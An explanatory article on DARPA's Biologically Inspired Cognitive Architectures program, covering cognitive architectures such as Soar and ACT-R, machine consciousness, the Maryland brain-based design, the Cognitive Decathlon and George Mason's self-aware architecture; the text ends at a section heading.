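# DARPA's Biologically Inspired Cognitive Architectures program, the BICA Society and machine consciousness

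## What are cognitive architectures and machine consciousness?

Biologically Inspired Cognitive Architectures (BICA) was a research program of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), part of the United States Department of Defense. In 2005 the agency began paying teams to design software modeled on the whole human mind. It cancelled the program after the design phase, but some participants kept the name for two symposia and then for a scientific society with a yearly conference. The program and the meetings also attracted researchers who hoped to build conscious machines.

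DARPA is the Defense Department's central research and development organization. *Artificial Intelligence Merges With Neuroscience*, a 2006 report on the program in Neurology Reviews, credited the agency with a part in stealth technology and the Internet, and quoted one of its deputy office directors as saying that it was interested only in revolutionary change. DARPA's Information Processing Technology Office (IPTO), which paid for research on computing, ran BICA. DARPA often chooses its projects through a Broad Agency Announcement, which describes a problem and publicly invites proposals for work on it. A program manager, in this case David Gunning, then oversees the winning teams. BICA's teams were based mainly at universities, according to Route Fifty's *No robot left behind?* (2007). IPTO also solicited proposals for "cognitive systems" that could reason in a variety of ways, and supported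 an assessment of existing cognitive architectures by Rolfe and Haugh of the Institute for Defense Analyses.

### Cognitive architectures

A cognitive architecture is a fixed software design for a whole mind that can run many tasks. It specifies the mind's memories, processes and control. Laird (2022), in *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar*, lists the parts as the memory systems, data representations, processes and interfaces of an intelligent agent, all independent of any task. Unlike a chess program, a cognitive architecture has no game or trade built into it. A programmer can load the facts and rules of chess, or the system can learn them, without changing the modules or the connections among them.

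Soar and ACT-R, the two best-known architectures, share a basic cycle. Perception updates a working memory, which holds the current situation and goals. A procedural memory holds knowledge of how to act, mostly as rules with conditions and actions. The system selects one action whose conditions match working memory and carries it out. The action may add an entry to working memory, retrieve something from long-term memory or send a motor command. In models of human behavior, one cycle takes about 50 milliseconds. Complex thought in this scheme is a long series of these small steps, with no separate module for planning or language.

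Soar, which Laird develops at the University of Michigan as a basis for general AI agents, selects one operator (a unit of deliberate action) at a time. When its rules leave the choice open, it sets up a subproblem, solves it and compiles the solution into a new rule. ACT-R, built mainly to model human behavior, chooses among rules that match the contents of a few small buffers. The speed of each recall depends on the memory's activation, a number that reflects how recently and how often the system used that memory. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (Fan and Lan, 2026) describes Soar's design as a way to recover from a specific failure of control without repeating the same search, and ACT-R's as a way to retrieve information from a large memory under time limits.

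Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2016), in *A Review of 40 Years in Cognitive Architecture Research*, put the number of cognitive architectures at around three hundred and reviewed 84, of which 49 were still active. They found little agreement on what counts as one. Laird would exclude toolkits for building agents, and the cognitive scientist Ron Sun reserves the term for models of human mental processes, but surveys of the field include many systems that neither would accept. Kotseruba and Tsotsos also warn against confusing an architecture with the agents that run on it. For example, Rosie, an agent built in Soar, has a perceptual system for physical sensors that Soar itself lacks. The same care applies to claims about consciousness, since a feature that a programmer added for one demonstration is not evidence about the underlying architecture.

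### What "biologically inspired" adds

*DARPA Biologically-Inspired Cognitive Architectures Program* (Allbright, 2005), a mailing-list post, reproduces part of DARPA's call for proposals. In the call, DARPA said that traditional artificial intelligence had many achievements but had fallen short of "integrated, versatile, intelligent systems". It also said that fifteen years of intensive neuroscience had made it feasible to base an architecture on knowledge of the brain. DARPA therefore asked for theories and designs based on psychology and neurobiology.

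"Biologically inspired" here means that design ideas should come from evidence about how natural minds work. A design need not simulate neurons, and one that based its memory systems on psychological experiments could qualify. Other work modeled the brain more directly, including that of Randall O'Reilly's group at the University of Colorado, which he described to Neurology Reviews. The group's model of the posterior cortex could recognize 100 everyday objects despite changes in size, rotation and position. Other models covered the hippocampus, for memory of events, and the prefrontal cortex, for tests such as naming the ink color of a word that spells a different color. O'Reilly planned to join the models into one architecture.

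Kotseruba and Tsotsos sort architectures by how they represent knowledge. Symbolic architectures use rules to manipulate explicit symbols, emergent ones use networks of simple units, and hybrids combine the two. Many emergent architectures are biologically inspired, but they remain a small group, and most designs begun after 2000 are hybrids. Richard Granger, a neuroscientist on another of the funded teams, defended the turn to biology by pointing out that engineers built flying machines on the aerodynamic principles that flying animals use. The comparison is fair, but it leaves open how much of the animal an engineer has to copy, since airplanes fly without flapping their wings.

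### Machine consciousness

Machine consciousness is a field of research that tries to model consciousness in machines or to produce it in them. Researchers who model consciousness use computers much as meteorologists do, to test whether a theory is coherent and find out what it predicts. Researchers who try to produce consciousness want to build a machine that has experiences of its own.

Gamez (2008), in *Progress in machine consciousness*, divided the field into four areas, which he numbered MC1 to MC4:

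- MC1: machines with the outward behavior that people associate with consciousness;
- MC2: machines with the cognitive characteristics associated with it, such as imagination, emotion or a model of the self;
- MC3: machines with an architecture that some theory claims to be a cause or correlate of human consciousness;
- MC4: machines that are phenomenally conscious, or, as Gamez (2019) put it in *Four preconditions for solving MC4 machine consciousness*, have experiences comparable to human ones.

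Only work on MC4 requires real experience to succeed. Gamez compares the other areas to economics, where a computer can model the price of gold without containing any gold. A simulation of fear may likewise contain no fear. Elamrani (2025), in *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness*, makes the same distinction with the terms "weak" and "strong" artificial consciousness. The terms follow the philosopher John Searle, who distinguished using a computer to study the mind from claiming that the programmed computer has one.

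In practice, a single project may pursue both aims. CyberChild, a simulated infant that Rodney Cotterill was still developing in 2006, had a stomach, a bladder and a blood glucose level that fell until a human operator understood its signals and provided milk. Cotterill used a simulated nervous system based on the anatomy of the brain to look for the neural processes behind consciousness, and he thought the simulation might itself become conscious.

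How far apart the aims are depends on the researcher's theory of consciousness. Bernard Baars's global workspace theory, for example, holds that a content becomes conscious when it wins a competition and is broadcast to many specialized processes. A programmer can build both the competition and the broadcast. The same program would have conscious contents if the theory fully explains what makes a content conscious, but would only be a model if the theory describes just what consciousness does in people. The two fields overlap here because a program with specialized processes, a shared workspace and a rule for admission to it is a cognitive architecture.

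Machine consciousness was a small field when DARPA issued its call. Participants in a May 2001 workshop at the Banbury Center in Cold Spring Harbor generally agreed that computers or robots could in principle be conscious one day. Gamez counted ten meetings on the subject between 2001 and 2008. He described CRONOS, a project built around a robot with a humanlike skeleton and muscles, as one of the few large projects with funding explicitly for machine consciousness. Elamrani searched Google Scholar for the field's two usual names and found only 166 results from 1950 to 2009. Funding for whole-mind software could help researchers in the field even if it was awarded under another heading.

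### Experience, function, self-awareness and metacognition

Four terms need to be distinguished, and one example is enough to do it. A woman in a restaurant bites into a curry listed as mild on the menu, but it is very hot.

*Phenomenal consciousness* is subjective experience: there being something it is like to be her, with that burn on her tongue.

*Functional consciousness* is the work that consciousness is thought to do, such as selecting information and making it available to the whole system. When a diner notices that her curry is spicy, that information displaces the conversation she was following. She can then use it for any purpose, such as reaching for the yoghurt, warning her friend or remembering the dish. *How Metacognitive Architectures Remember Their Own Thoughts* (Nolte, Pomarlan et al., 2025) also uses spicy food to contrast what the taste is like with the usable statement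 that the food is spicy. The contrast comes from the philosopher Ned Block, who called the usable side "access consciousness". Stan Franklin, whose LIDA architecture builds on global workspace theory, spoke of phenomenal and functional consciousness.

In the BICA texts, *self-awareness* is a system's ability to represent and reason about its own mental states. The woman thinks, "I believed this was mild, I believed it because of the menu, and I was wrong." She is now thinking about one of her own beliefs, when a moment ago she was thinking about the curry.

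*Metacognition* is monitoring and controlling one's own thinking. A person does both when she notices that she cannot weigh her friend's argument while her mouth burns, and puts off her answer. Nolte and colleagues call a system metacognitive if it uses a model of itself when interacting with itself. Metacognition therefore needs some of the self-representation that self-awareness provides, but it also involves regulation. A person can describe her own beliefs accurately without ever changing how she thinks. Writers do not always distinguish these terms, and the psychologist Ann Brown once called research on metacognition a "many-headed monster of obscure parentage".

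Suppose the woman is replaced by a kitchen robot with a sensor for capsaicin, the compound that makes chili hot. The sensor's reading outcompetes the other current signals, and the control program sends it to the modules for speech, movement and memory. The robot adds yoghurt and issues a warning. This is functional consciousness, at least in outline. The robot's memory also records that its own estimate was "mild", that the estimate came from the menu and that it was false. This record gives the robot self-awareness in the BICA sense. If another routine reads the record and lowers the weight that the planner gives to menus, the robot also has metacognition.

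Cognitive architectures can record and reason about their own processing using ordinary engineering. When Soar fails to select or apply an action, it creates a substate in working memory that describes the reason for the failure. Laird calls this an entry for metacognitive reasoning. Nolte and colleagues found 36 architectures that store records of their own processing. They illustrate this with a household robot that plans to hang the laundry outside, keeps a trace of its planning and can revise the affected decisions when the forecast changes to rain. An engineer can confirm all of this by reading the code and the logs.

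The robot's code and logs don't settle whether it feels a burn. Functionalists hold that a mental state such as pain is best defined by the role it plays, whatever the hardware. On this view, a machine would be in pain if one of its states played the whole role of pain. Block objected with a thought experiment, retold by Elamrani, in which a hundred billion people linked by radio each do the job of one neuron and together copy the functional organization of a brain. Block found it implausible that this crowd has an experience of its own. David Chalmers and others imagined a "zombie", a being with the same functional organization as a person but no inner life. They argued that if such a being is even coherent, a description of functions leaves out experience.

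These arguments appeal to intuitions that a committed functionalist will reject. Other philosophers and scientists think that experience requires a living body, while some think that it is everywhere and that even a thermostat may have a trace of it. Gamez reports Stevan Harnad's argument that once robots reproduce most human behavior, people will have to attribute experience to them, because behavior is the only guide anyone has. Elamrani therefore leaves open how to classify a machine that performs all the functions of human consciousness. The kitchen robot performs very few of them, so a functionalist could deny that it feels anything, while someone who thinks thermostats are conscious could say that it does, even if both agree on how its program works.

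A claim that a machine is self-aware can therefore be true and testable without settling whether the machine has experiences. Architecture researchers had their own reasons to make such claims. Allen Newell, whose *Unified Theories of Cognition* (1990) shaped the field, had included self-awareness in his criteria for a cognitive architecture, along with learning and real-time operation. The vocabulary can still mislead outsiders. Nolte and colleagues write throughout of a machine's "metacognitive experiences", but explain that they mean only representations that the system can inspect.

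### Three uses of the name BICA

BICA can refer to DARPA's program, a community of researchers or a type of system. The program consisted of Phase I, a year of design work that began in October 2005, and a planned Phase II, in which teams would have built and tested the designs. The community is the people who meet at the BICA symposia and conferences, and papers given there need not have any connection with DARPA. "A BICA" is any architecture of the kind described above. *BICA. Biologically Inspired Cognitive Architectures 2009*, Conscious Robots' announcement of the second symposium, already used the term for a "powerful new approach" and did not mention a military program in its opening lines. *BICA 2026*, the BICA Society's latest call for papers, uses "Biologically Inspired" for the conference and "Brain-Inspired" for the systems. Its topics include introspection, metacognitive reasoning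 and self-awareness.

The main dates are these:

- 2005: DARPA's call for proposals
- 2007: confirmation that DARPA had cancelled the program
- 2008: first BICA symposium
- 2010: BICA Society and its first conference, in Washington, D.C.
- 2026: seventeenth annual meeting, scheduled for September 9–12 in Mérida, Mexico

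## What did DARPA ask for, and whom did it pay?

### The ingredients of a mind

About a year before it issued the BICA call, DARPA had a list of what a humanlike mind would need. Rolfe and Haugh (2004) drew it up in *Integrated Cognition*, at the Institute for Defense Analyses, for another program DARPA was considering. That program was meant to produce a system that could learn and reason like an inexperienced five-year-old and then, in the program's third and fourth years, take on problems of military interest. The list is a diagram with six axes, and the abilities on each axis get harder toward the outer end.

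| Axis | Innermost ability | Outermost ability |
|---|---|---|
| Levels of mind | Instinct | Self-conscious thought |
| Unification | Reaction | Consciousness |
| Learning strategies | Rote learning | Exploration and discovery |
| Reasoning domains | Time | Purposes and taboos |
| Reasoning mechanisms | Deduction | Analogy |
| Knowledge abstraction | Facts about meaning | Lessons drawn from stories |

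Rolfe and Haugh took the levels of mind from a draft of *The Emotion Machine* by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence. In Minsky's example, a woman named Joan hears a car while crossing a street and turns her head by instinct. Later she thinks over her decision to run, remembers her injured knee and realizes that she could have been killed. She needs a model of herself to think this, and Rolfe and Haugh call this level "self-reflective". The top level, "self-conscious", is a concern with how one looks to other people, as when Joan wonders what her friends would have thought of her. BICA researchers use the term "self-awareness" for something one or two steps lower.

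Unification is how a system combines its parts to produce behavior. Rolfe and Haugh define its hardest form, consciousness, as behavior in which thinking, emotion and motivation work together as they do in people. They expected that a system that behaved this way might pass the Turing test, in which a judge questions a person and a machine through a terminal and tries to tell which is which. The example architecture in their report includes a chart for "apparent conscious behavior". A machine could meet their definition without having any experiences, so the goal was MC1 in Gamez's terms.

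Rolfe and Haugh then asked the developers of fifteen systems, including Soar and ACT-R, which of the ingredients their designs covered. Most of the abilities lay near the center of the diagram. The systems were weak at self-reflection, and they learned mainly by refining knowledge that programmers had given them. Developers have little reason to underrate their own work, so these gaps were probably real. One of the newer designs, from HRL Laboratories and the University of California, Los Angeles, was called the Self-Aware Adaptive Generalization Engine (SAGE).

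The survey carried a notice that it did not give the Defense Department's official position, and Rolfe and Haugh called their diagram only a starting point. The survey is still good evidence that people planning research for DARPA were willing to list consciousness as an engineering goal, provided they could define it by what a machine does.

### The 2005 call

DARPA had published the BICA call, BAA 05-18, by August 22, 2005, when Allbright posted its opening paragraphs. The agency first asked for theories and designs. In a later phase, it wanted working models that could simulate human behavior and approach human performance "in a wide range of situations".

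In its call, DARPA criticized traditional AI's "classic formal knowledge modeling technology", meaning programs that reason from facts and rules written in a formal notation. In a later statement, which Route Fifty quoted, the agency said that engineers could write specialized software for almost any well-defined problem, but that this software lacked the general and flexible learning of humans.

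The call divided the work into tasks. Under Task 1, according to the blog post *Biologically-Inspired Cognitive Architectures (BICA)* (2009), teams were to produce psychological theories covering as many cognitive activities as possible. Gunning told Neurology Reviews that the winning proposals all involved developing theories of cognition, mapping cognitive functions to structures in the brain, or designing architectures based on psychology and neurobiology, which gives some idea of the other tasks.

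DARPA also attached an appendix, "Functional Primitives of the Human Brain (An Initial List)", with about 400 entries covering thought, language, social life, emotion, the senses and movement. The blog post gives four of them: imprinting, combinatorial creativity, gustatory learning and frustration. No readable copy of the full list seems to be available, so it is unknown whether consciousness or self-awareness was on it. The four entries don't help much, because "frustration", for example, could refer to a feeling or only to the effect of a blocked goal on behavior.

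### The teams and their aims

Phase I began in October 2005 and, according to *Neurology Reviews*, was expected to run through November 2006. *Route Fifty* describes the same work as the program's first year, which would make it a month or two shorter. DARPA hoped to start recruiting teams for Phase II in the fall of 2006 and to have more complete models built and tested within four to five years. *Route Fifty* reported in 2007 that Phase II was under way and that DARPA was seeking proposals for it, but this was at best premature. Shane Mueller, whose group had designed the tests for Phase II, stated in *Is the Turing Test Still Relevant?* (2008) that DARPA had not funded any phase after the first.

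DARPA paid eight teams. Neurology Reviews named fifteen institutions whose researchers took part:

- Universities: Carnegie Mellon, Colorado, Emory, George Mason, Harvard, Maryland, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Michigan, Pittsburgh, Rutgers and Southern California
- Companies: AlgoTek, Hughes Research Laboratories, Klein Associates and Numenta

The magazine did not group the institutions by team, and its list was incomplete. It omitted, for example, the University of California, Irvine, where Granger worked. Several of the listed institutions had also supplied systems for Rolfe and Haugh's survey, including Michigan (Soar), Carnegie Mellon (ACT-R) and Hughes Research Laboratories (SAGE). Gunning said some teams were extending models they already had, while others were starting from scratch.

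The projects differed widely in how much of the mind they covered. Anna Tsao of AlgoTek led the team that included Granger, who was trying to work out the elementary operations of brain circuits. He likened these operations to a computer's instruction set and thought the brain assembled more complex procedures from them. Mark Gluck's group at Rutgers was modeling the hippocampus and its part in linking sensation, learning, memory and action. O'Reilly's group in Colorado was combining its models of three brain areas. The George Mason team instead designed an architecture around a system's representation of its own mental states.

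The people involved disagreed about the program's purpose. O'Reilly told Neurology Reviews that the long-term goal was "to finally solve the artificial intelligence problem". Machines could then do virtually anything humans do, he said, but better, faster and more cheaply. He expected major progress within five to ten years from "gluing these existing models together" and giving them harder tasks. Gluck spoke of computer systems that could replace soldiers on the battlefield in many situations.

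Gunning, who managed the program, described a more modest goal. He wanted systems that processed information in a humanlike way for specific applications, not "general computer systems that think like humans". Each would be highly skilled at its own job and able to apply its knowledge to similar situations, but would have nothing like a person's general knowledge and abilities. Still, he was "very confident" that within five years researchers would have models dramatically closer to human cognition.

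The call's wording is closer to O'Reilly's version. Human performance across "a wide range of situations" describes general intelligence, and 400 functions are a lot for a specialized application. Gunning may have been distinguishing the products DARPA expected from the science that would lead to them, but anyone who read only the call had good reason to think DARPA wanted a whole mind. None of the three men mentioned consciousness in these interviews.

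### Maryland's brain-based design

The University of Maryland team used its funding to design an architecture that took the brain as its starting point. Its members came from computer science, kinesiology and psychiatric research, among other fields. Eight months into Phase I, Reggia, Tagamets and colleagues (2006) set out the design in *Development of a Large-Scale Integrated Neurocognitive Architecture*. They thought cognition should emerge as networks of simple units learn, rather than being programmed in directly.

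The team first had to decide which parts of the brain do what. It compiled the evidence in a separate catalog, *A Behavior-to-Brain Map*, which links behavioral functions to brain regions in a network of concepts. This was hard because neuroscientists disagreed about where some kinds of memory and language are located, and because many functions are spread over several regions, which often contribute to other functions too.

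Reggia and colleagues copied the brain's organization at a coarse scale. The smallest unit is a "cell" that represents all the neurons in a small volume of brain tissue, such as a column of cortex. Cells form flat grids called regions, which correspond to areas such as the primary visual cortex. Pathways connect the regions into systems for functions such as vision or language, and these systems make up the architecture. Working memory is a lasting pattern of activity across the cells, while long-term memory is stored mostly in the strengths of the connections.

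Each region and pathway also has a property as a whole: a region has an activity level, and a pathway has an adjustable strength. These let one region switch another on or off, or open and close the route between two others. Regions therefore compete for activity, and the outcome helps determine what the whole system does next. Reggia and colleagues describe this as one aspect of attention. Baars's theory also involves competition, but Reggia and colleagues offered theirs as an efficient way to control a large network, not as a theory of consciousness.

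Training everything at once would have been impractical, so the team planned a "learning agenda", loosely modeled on child development, in which parts of the system would learn separately before learning together. Route Fifty quoted the Maryland scientists as saying they wanted an agent with many of a child's abilities and without a large initial store of knowledge.

The team built and tested three systems.

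*Word learning.* The first model was based on a classic neurological theory of language, in which Wernicke's area handles comprehension, Broca's area handles speech production and the arcuate fasciculus, a bundle of fibers, connects them. The model had fifteen regions across two hemispheres. It was trained on fifty words, each given as a sequence of speech sounds with a line drawing of the object, and had to repeat the words and name the objects in the drawings. In ten runs with different starting weights, it scored above 90 percent on repetition, naming, fluency and recognition. The tests used the training words, so they measured how well the model had learned those words but not how it would handle new ones.

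The team then disabled 75 percent of the connections in the model's left arcuate fasciculus. Repetition and naming fell below 40 percent, fluency fell much less, and recognition did not fall at all. Similarly, people with damage there often understand and produce speech but have trouble repeating what they hear. The same damage on the right had little effect, partly because the team had made the left hemisphere learn faster. More surprisingly, damage to Wernicke's area hurt repetition but left the model producing about the right number of sounds, much like patients who speak fluently without making sense.

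In delayed match-to-sample, a standard memory test, a person sees a shape, waits through a delay in which other shapes sometimes appear, and then says whether a new shape matches the first. In the model, information passed through a series of visual regions to the prefrontal cortex, where two groups of units kept each other active, which preserved the memory during the delay. Another circuit decided whether the new shape matched.

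For its main result, the team devised an algorithm that adjusted the strengths of the model's pathways until average activity in each region matched the activity in human brain scans. The algorithm found the correct connections in artificial data where they were already known. The team then applied it to scans of healthy volunteers and people with schizophrenia, taken during a memory task with words. The groups differed most in the connections between the temporal and frontal lobes, consistent with other imaging studies. Weakening the model's prefrontal circuit also made its memory easier to disrupt, as happens in schizophrenia.

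*Sensorimotor control.* The third model moved a simulated arm toward visual targets and had to adapt when the relation between the hand and a cursor on a screen changed. It learned through two circuits. One, based on the basal ganglia, tried new mappings from vision to movement and reinforced those that worked. The other, based on the cerebellum, steadily corrected errors. When learning in the basal ganglia circuit was switched off, the model's errors resembled those of people with Parkinson's disease. Its simulated brain activity also rose in two regions where experimenters had found increases in people adapting to a similar change.

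These are respectable results in computational neuroscience, but weaker evidence for a general intelligence, since each model did one kind of task and the team had not yet joined the three. Reggia and colleagues thought a brain-based machine that could compete with people was a realistic long-term goal. For the next five years, though, they recommended combining neural networks with conventional symbolic methods.

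They kept to that view in their final report, *The Maryland Large-Scale Integrated Neurocognitive Architecture* (Reggia, Tagamets and colleagues, 2008), which proposed a three-tiered design combining neural networks, symbolic AI and methods from artificial life. They also built and evaluated a small prototype called mini-Roboscout. DARPA had turned to the brain because symbolic AI had fallen short, but one of the teams most committed to a brain-based approach had now decided that it still needed symbolic AI for the time being.

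### The Cognitive Decathlon

If Phase II had gone ahead, DARPA would have needed a way to compare such different designs. Mueller's group at Klein Associates received Phase I money to devise one, and called part of it the Cognitive Decathlon.

The idea was older than BICA. Robert Simpson and Charles Twardy's *Refining the Cognitive Decathlon* (2008) traces it to a researcher named Vere, who in the early 1990s wanted a contest that would reward well-rounded systems over specialists. In January 2005, IPTO held a workshop to find a "Cognitive Grand Challenge" that could match the success of its contest for driverless vehicles. Participants received a report on why earlier proposals had failed. It recommended a test that tricks and brute computing power could not beat, that required several mental abilities together, and that the public would find compelling.

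Mueller rejected the obvious candidate, the usual Turing test by typed conversation, mainly on practical grounds. He wrote that almost no one doing advanced research in AI or cognitive science was trying to pass it, and that the best-known competition based on it had become a contest for chatbots. Researchers who took it seriously tended to regard it as impossibly hard. The test also left out much of what the field had come to study, including vision, movement and robotics.

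Mueller kept Turing's basic idea of comparing a machine's behavior with that of a being everyone accepts as intelligent. He pointed out that a tester must choose what kind of behavior to compare, how close the match must be and whom to compare the machine with. For the kind of behavior, he followed Stevan Harnad, who had argued that the most useful test would cover everything people do with their senses and bodies. Such a test includes conversation, so it is harder than Turing's. Mueller compensated by relaxing the other two requirements. The machine would be compared with a two-year-old, and at first it would only have to do the tasks competently.

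The decathlon was one of three kinds of test. "Challenge scenarios" were complex problems that only an integrated system could solve, and "biovalidity assessments" would check whether a design really worked like a brain or was ordinary AI with anatomical labels. The decathlon tested the component skills. Despite its name, it had 23 tasks:

| Area | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Vision | Recognizing an object, a difference in size, a rotated object and an event |
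| Search and navigation | Spotting a target, moving to it, visiting several targets, finding a hidden target and learning where targets tend to be |
| Manual control and learning | Copying hand movements, one-handed actions, two-handed actions, the use of a device and the goal behind someone's use of a device |
| Knowledge | Remembering particular scenes and learning categories |
| Language | Learning nouns, adjectives, prepositions, simple verbs and verbs that relate several objects |
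| Simple motor control | Moving the eyes and aiming the hand |

Each system would control a body, either a robot or a figure in a realistic virtual world. Mueller wanted one flexible system to learn all the tasks, and he wanted to discourage teams from combining separate pieces of software, one for each task. The tasks would get harder as the program went on.

Psychologists had already studied most of the tasks, so the agents could be compared with people. In one task, the agent has to visit several lights in a room, a version of the traveling salesman problem. When there are many stops, a computer can take impractically long to find the shortest route. People usually find a route only about 5 percent longer than the shortest, and their time grows in proportion to the number of stops. An agent would score mainly for reaching all the lights, and secondarily for showing the same pattern as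 people.

Mueller also described stricter standards for later use. An agent might have to make the errors that people typically make, or produce results that no one could pick out from a set of human results, so a machine could fail by performing too well. He argued that simulated teammates and opponents in training are more useful if they fail as people do. Comparing a system's errors with people's could also show whether a system meant to resemble the brain actually did.

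Simpson and Twardy, whose work DARPA partly funded, checked the decathlon against the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, a theory of human intelligence based on statistical analysis of many test results. The model divides intelligence into ten broad abilities, each to be measured by at least two different tests. They found that the decathlon covered visual processing and long-term memory well. They recommended adding tests of fluid intelligence (reasoning about unfamiliar problems), reading and writing, reaction time, processing speed and knowledge of numbers.

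Simpson and Twardy's own table does list four of the search and navigation tasks as tests of processing speed, one of the five. They think one of those tasks, learning where targets tend to be, may also test fluid intelligence, and so may the task of learning categories. The other three, reading and writing, reaction time and knowledge of numbers, have no task at all. Some of these gaps follow from aiming for the abilities of a two-year-old, who can't read or do arithmetic.

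To fill the gaps, Simpson and Twardy proposed tests from a battery designed to assess people for particular jobs. In one, the subject sorts cards by a rule that changes without warning. They also suggested a memory test modeled on experiments with scrub jays, birds that hide food and return for it. They warned that a special-purpose program could easily pass many such tests, so they favored tests that force an agent to switch between tasks. Other researchers had reported a 960-line program that got average human scores on several IQ tests.

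No decathlon task measured consciousness. The closest was the search for a hidden target, which Mueller said requires "some amount of metaknowledge" because the searcher must remember where it has already looked. A program can do that by keeping a list of places, without examining its own beliefs or monitoring its own reasoning, so the task tests neither self-awareness nor metacognition in any demanding sense. Simpson and Twardy's check against the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model was not designed to find this gap, because that model has no factor for consciousness either.

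Harnad's view that behavior is the only guide to other minds supports attributing experience to a machine only if it can do nearly everything people do. The decathlon sampled 23 skills of a toddler, so even a high score would not have met that standard. Consciousness had been at the outer edge of Rolfe and Haugh's diagram, but a team could have won every event without trying to make its machine conscious. The George Mason team, which made self-awareness central to its design, proposed its own tests.

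## How did the self-aware architecture that DARPA funded work?

Of the publicly described BICA designs, George Mason University's was the most closely related to consciousness. Kenneth De Jong, Alexei Samsonovich and Giorgio Ascoli developed it under a grant that ran from September 2005 to August 2007. Their final report, *An Integrated Self-Aware Cognitive Architecture* (Air Force Research Laboratory, 2008), describes a program that attributes its perceptions, plans and memories to a self. The team believed software needed such a self to keep acquiring new abilities as people do.

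### Why a proposal could say "self-aware"

DARPA (2002) had used the term first, in a press release of June 14, 2002, inviting proposals for "cognitive systems" that could reason, learn and adapt, "with facilities for self-awareness". It promised that these would literally be "systems that know what they're doing".

Ronald Brachman, the director of IPTO, argued for them in a speech that year, mostly on grounds of reliability. Software, he said, was becoming too large to secure and maintain, and it repeated its mistakes and could not explain them. He divided thinking into reactive processes, such as the habits of an experienced driver, deliberative ones, such as choosing a route, and reflective ones, such as noticing that one is getting nowhere and trying another approach. He said reflection is more powerful with self-awareness, which he described as the ability to realize, among other things,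 "that we are conscious, reasoning entities". *DARPA's New Cognitive Systems Vision* (Brachman and Lemnios, 2002) described the program to readers of a newsletter for computing researchers.

In April 2004, DARPA held a two-day workshop on self-aware computer systems in Washington. John McCarthy, another of the founders of artificial intelligence, began his slides, *What Will Self-Aware Computer Systems Be?* (McCarthy, 2004), by noting that DARPA wanted an answer to the question in the title and that there was a workshop. He thought the subject was ready for basic research. He wanted to work out which facts about itself a program would benefit from knowing, and was not concerned with the bare feeling of being a self, which interests some philosophers.

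Amir, Anderson and Chaudhri, in *Report on DARPA Workshop on Self-Aware Computer Systems*, separated three abilities that are easy to run together:

- Self-monitoring: the system checks and adjusts its own processes, as an operating system does.
- Self-explanation: the system can recount and justify what it did.
- Explicit self-awareness: the system has a full model of its own history, abilities, goals and knowledge, in a form that its general reasoning can use.

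The workshop was mainly about explicit self-awareness. Amir and his coauthors illustrated its value with an example from McCarthy: a self-aware swimming robot could, unlike a fish, review its past swimming while at rest to swim better next time. They also suggested Baars's global workspace as one way to build some features of human self-awareness, such as attention being drawn to violated expectations. They considered a general architecture for self-aware systems a long-term goal and did not think machines had to be self-aware in the way people are.

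The George Mason researchers knew about the workshop, since *Designing A Self-Aware Neuromorphic Hybrid* (Samsonovich and De Jong, 2005) cites a position statement written for it. The paper's opening sentence also shares the phrase "integrated, versatile, intelligent systems" with the BICA call. The match does not show who borrowed from whom, but the team and the agency were using the same language by 2005. "Self-aware" was therefore a safe word to put in a proposal, although nothing on record shows that it helped George Mason win the grant.

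The team gave "self-aware" a more ambitious meaning than the workshop had. Other programs could already refer to themselves, tell their own bodies from the rest of the world and attribute goals to others. Samsonovich and De Jong called these abilities "superficial byproducts" of the human sense of self. They wanted to build the humanlike self that Amir and colleagues thought machines did not need.

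### A self made of beliefs

The team took its account of the self from *Fundamental Principles and Mechanisms of the Conscious Self* (Samsonovich and Nadel, 2005), which assumes that the brain implements the self as a functional unit with a definite set of properties. Samsonovich and Nadel worked out these properties from introspection and from neurological disorders, which may show what happens when one property fails. A person with multiple personality, for example, seems to have lost the sense of being the same self at all times. Samsonovich and Nadel restated the properties as constraints, then described the same model again as a neural network. They also suggested where in the brain its parts might be, and used it to explain disorders including amnesia, autism, multiple personality and some forms of schizophrenia.

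Samsonovich and De Jong summarized the constraints as nine "self axioms". According to the axioms, the self:

1. exists as an abstract unit associated with a particular cognitive system;
2. is the only subject of all first-hand experiences represented in that system;
3. is the only author of the actions that the system initiates;
4. is unique, and stays the same over time and in all circumstances;
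5. has no parts;
6. is consistent with itself over time;
7. can act independently;
8. always has a location in the agent's body and in time;
9. is capable of self-awareness.

Samsonovich and De Jong stressed that these are beliefs, not facts. The program does have parts, and its actions come from many processes. The self is an "imaginary abstraction", but the program has to operate as if it had one. They claimed that people are born with the same axioms.

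They used this to define a self-aware agent as one that has an image of its self that obeys the axioms, attributes to that self all the first-hand experiences represented in the system, and believes that the self is responsible for whatever the agent initiates. A programmer could check all three conditions in the code, provided that "experience" means an entry that the program labels as an experience.

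Samsonovich was also interested in experience in the stronger sense. In *The Conscious Self*, Samsonovich and Ascoli (2005) discussed the self as the subject of experience, as distinct from a state of self-awareness. They argued that this subject could not be an illusion, and formulated their own axioms from Chalmers's framework for consciousness. In its final report to DARPA, the team cited Samsonovich and Nadel's functional account but did not cite this paper.

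### Schemas

The architecture is built from schemas, mental states and cognitive maps. A schema is a template for a kind of thing, such as an object, a relation, a rule or an action. It is a graph, a set of nodes joined by links. Every node has the same set of about 20 attributes, most of which usually keep their default values. The first node, the head, represents the schema itself. Other outer nodes, called terminals, connect to instances of other schemas. Inner nodes refer to further schemas or to "primitives", functions a programmer has written in advance.

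In the schema for one face of a cube, the terminals represent the four corners and the inner nodes represent the four edges. An early version of the program used this schema to recognize the faces in a line drawing of a cube. The program reproduced the Necker cube effect, in which the drawing seems to flip between two orientations. A schema for the traffic rule of yielding to the car on the right connects a car on the agent's right at one moment with the agent staying in place at the next.

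To use a schema, the program first copies it into working memory. It then binds the copy's nodes to items already there and checks whether the schema's conditions hold. If they do, it may carry out the schema.

An instructor could also teach the agent a new schema in words. To explain "to the right of the pillar", the instructor tells the agent to face the pillar, memorize the distance, turn right until the pillar is no longer straight ahead, and find the spot that lies ahead at the memorized distance. The agent then imagines going through the steps, generalizes them from the pillar to any object, and stores the result. For this last part it needs a "meta-schema", a schema that operates on other schemas. The team saw no limit to how complex the learned schemas could become, and this was a large part of what it meant by cognitive growth.

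Schemas also represent qualia, the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red. The schema for a quale is built into the system and has only one node. The single node fits the idea that redness has no parts. But it is only a label with attributes, and the team did not explain how it could come with a feeling.

### Mental states

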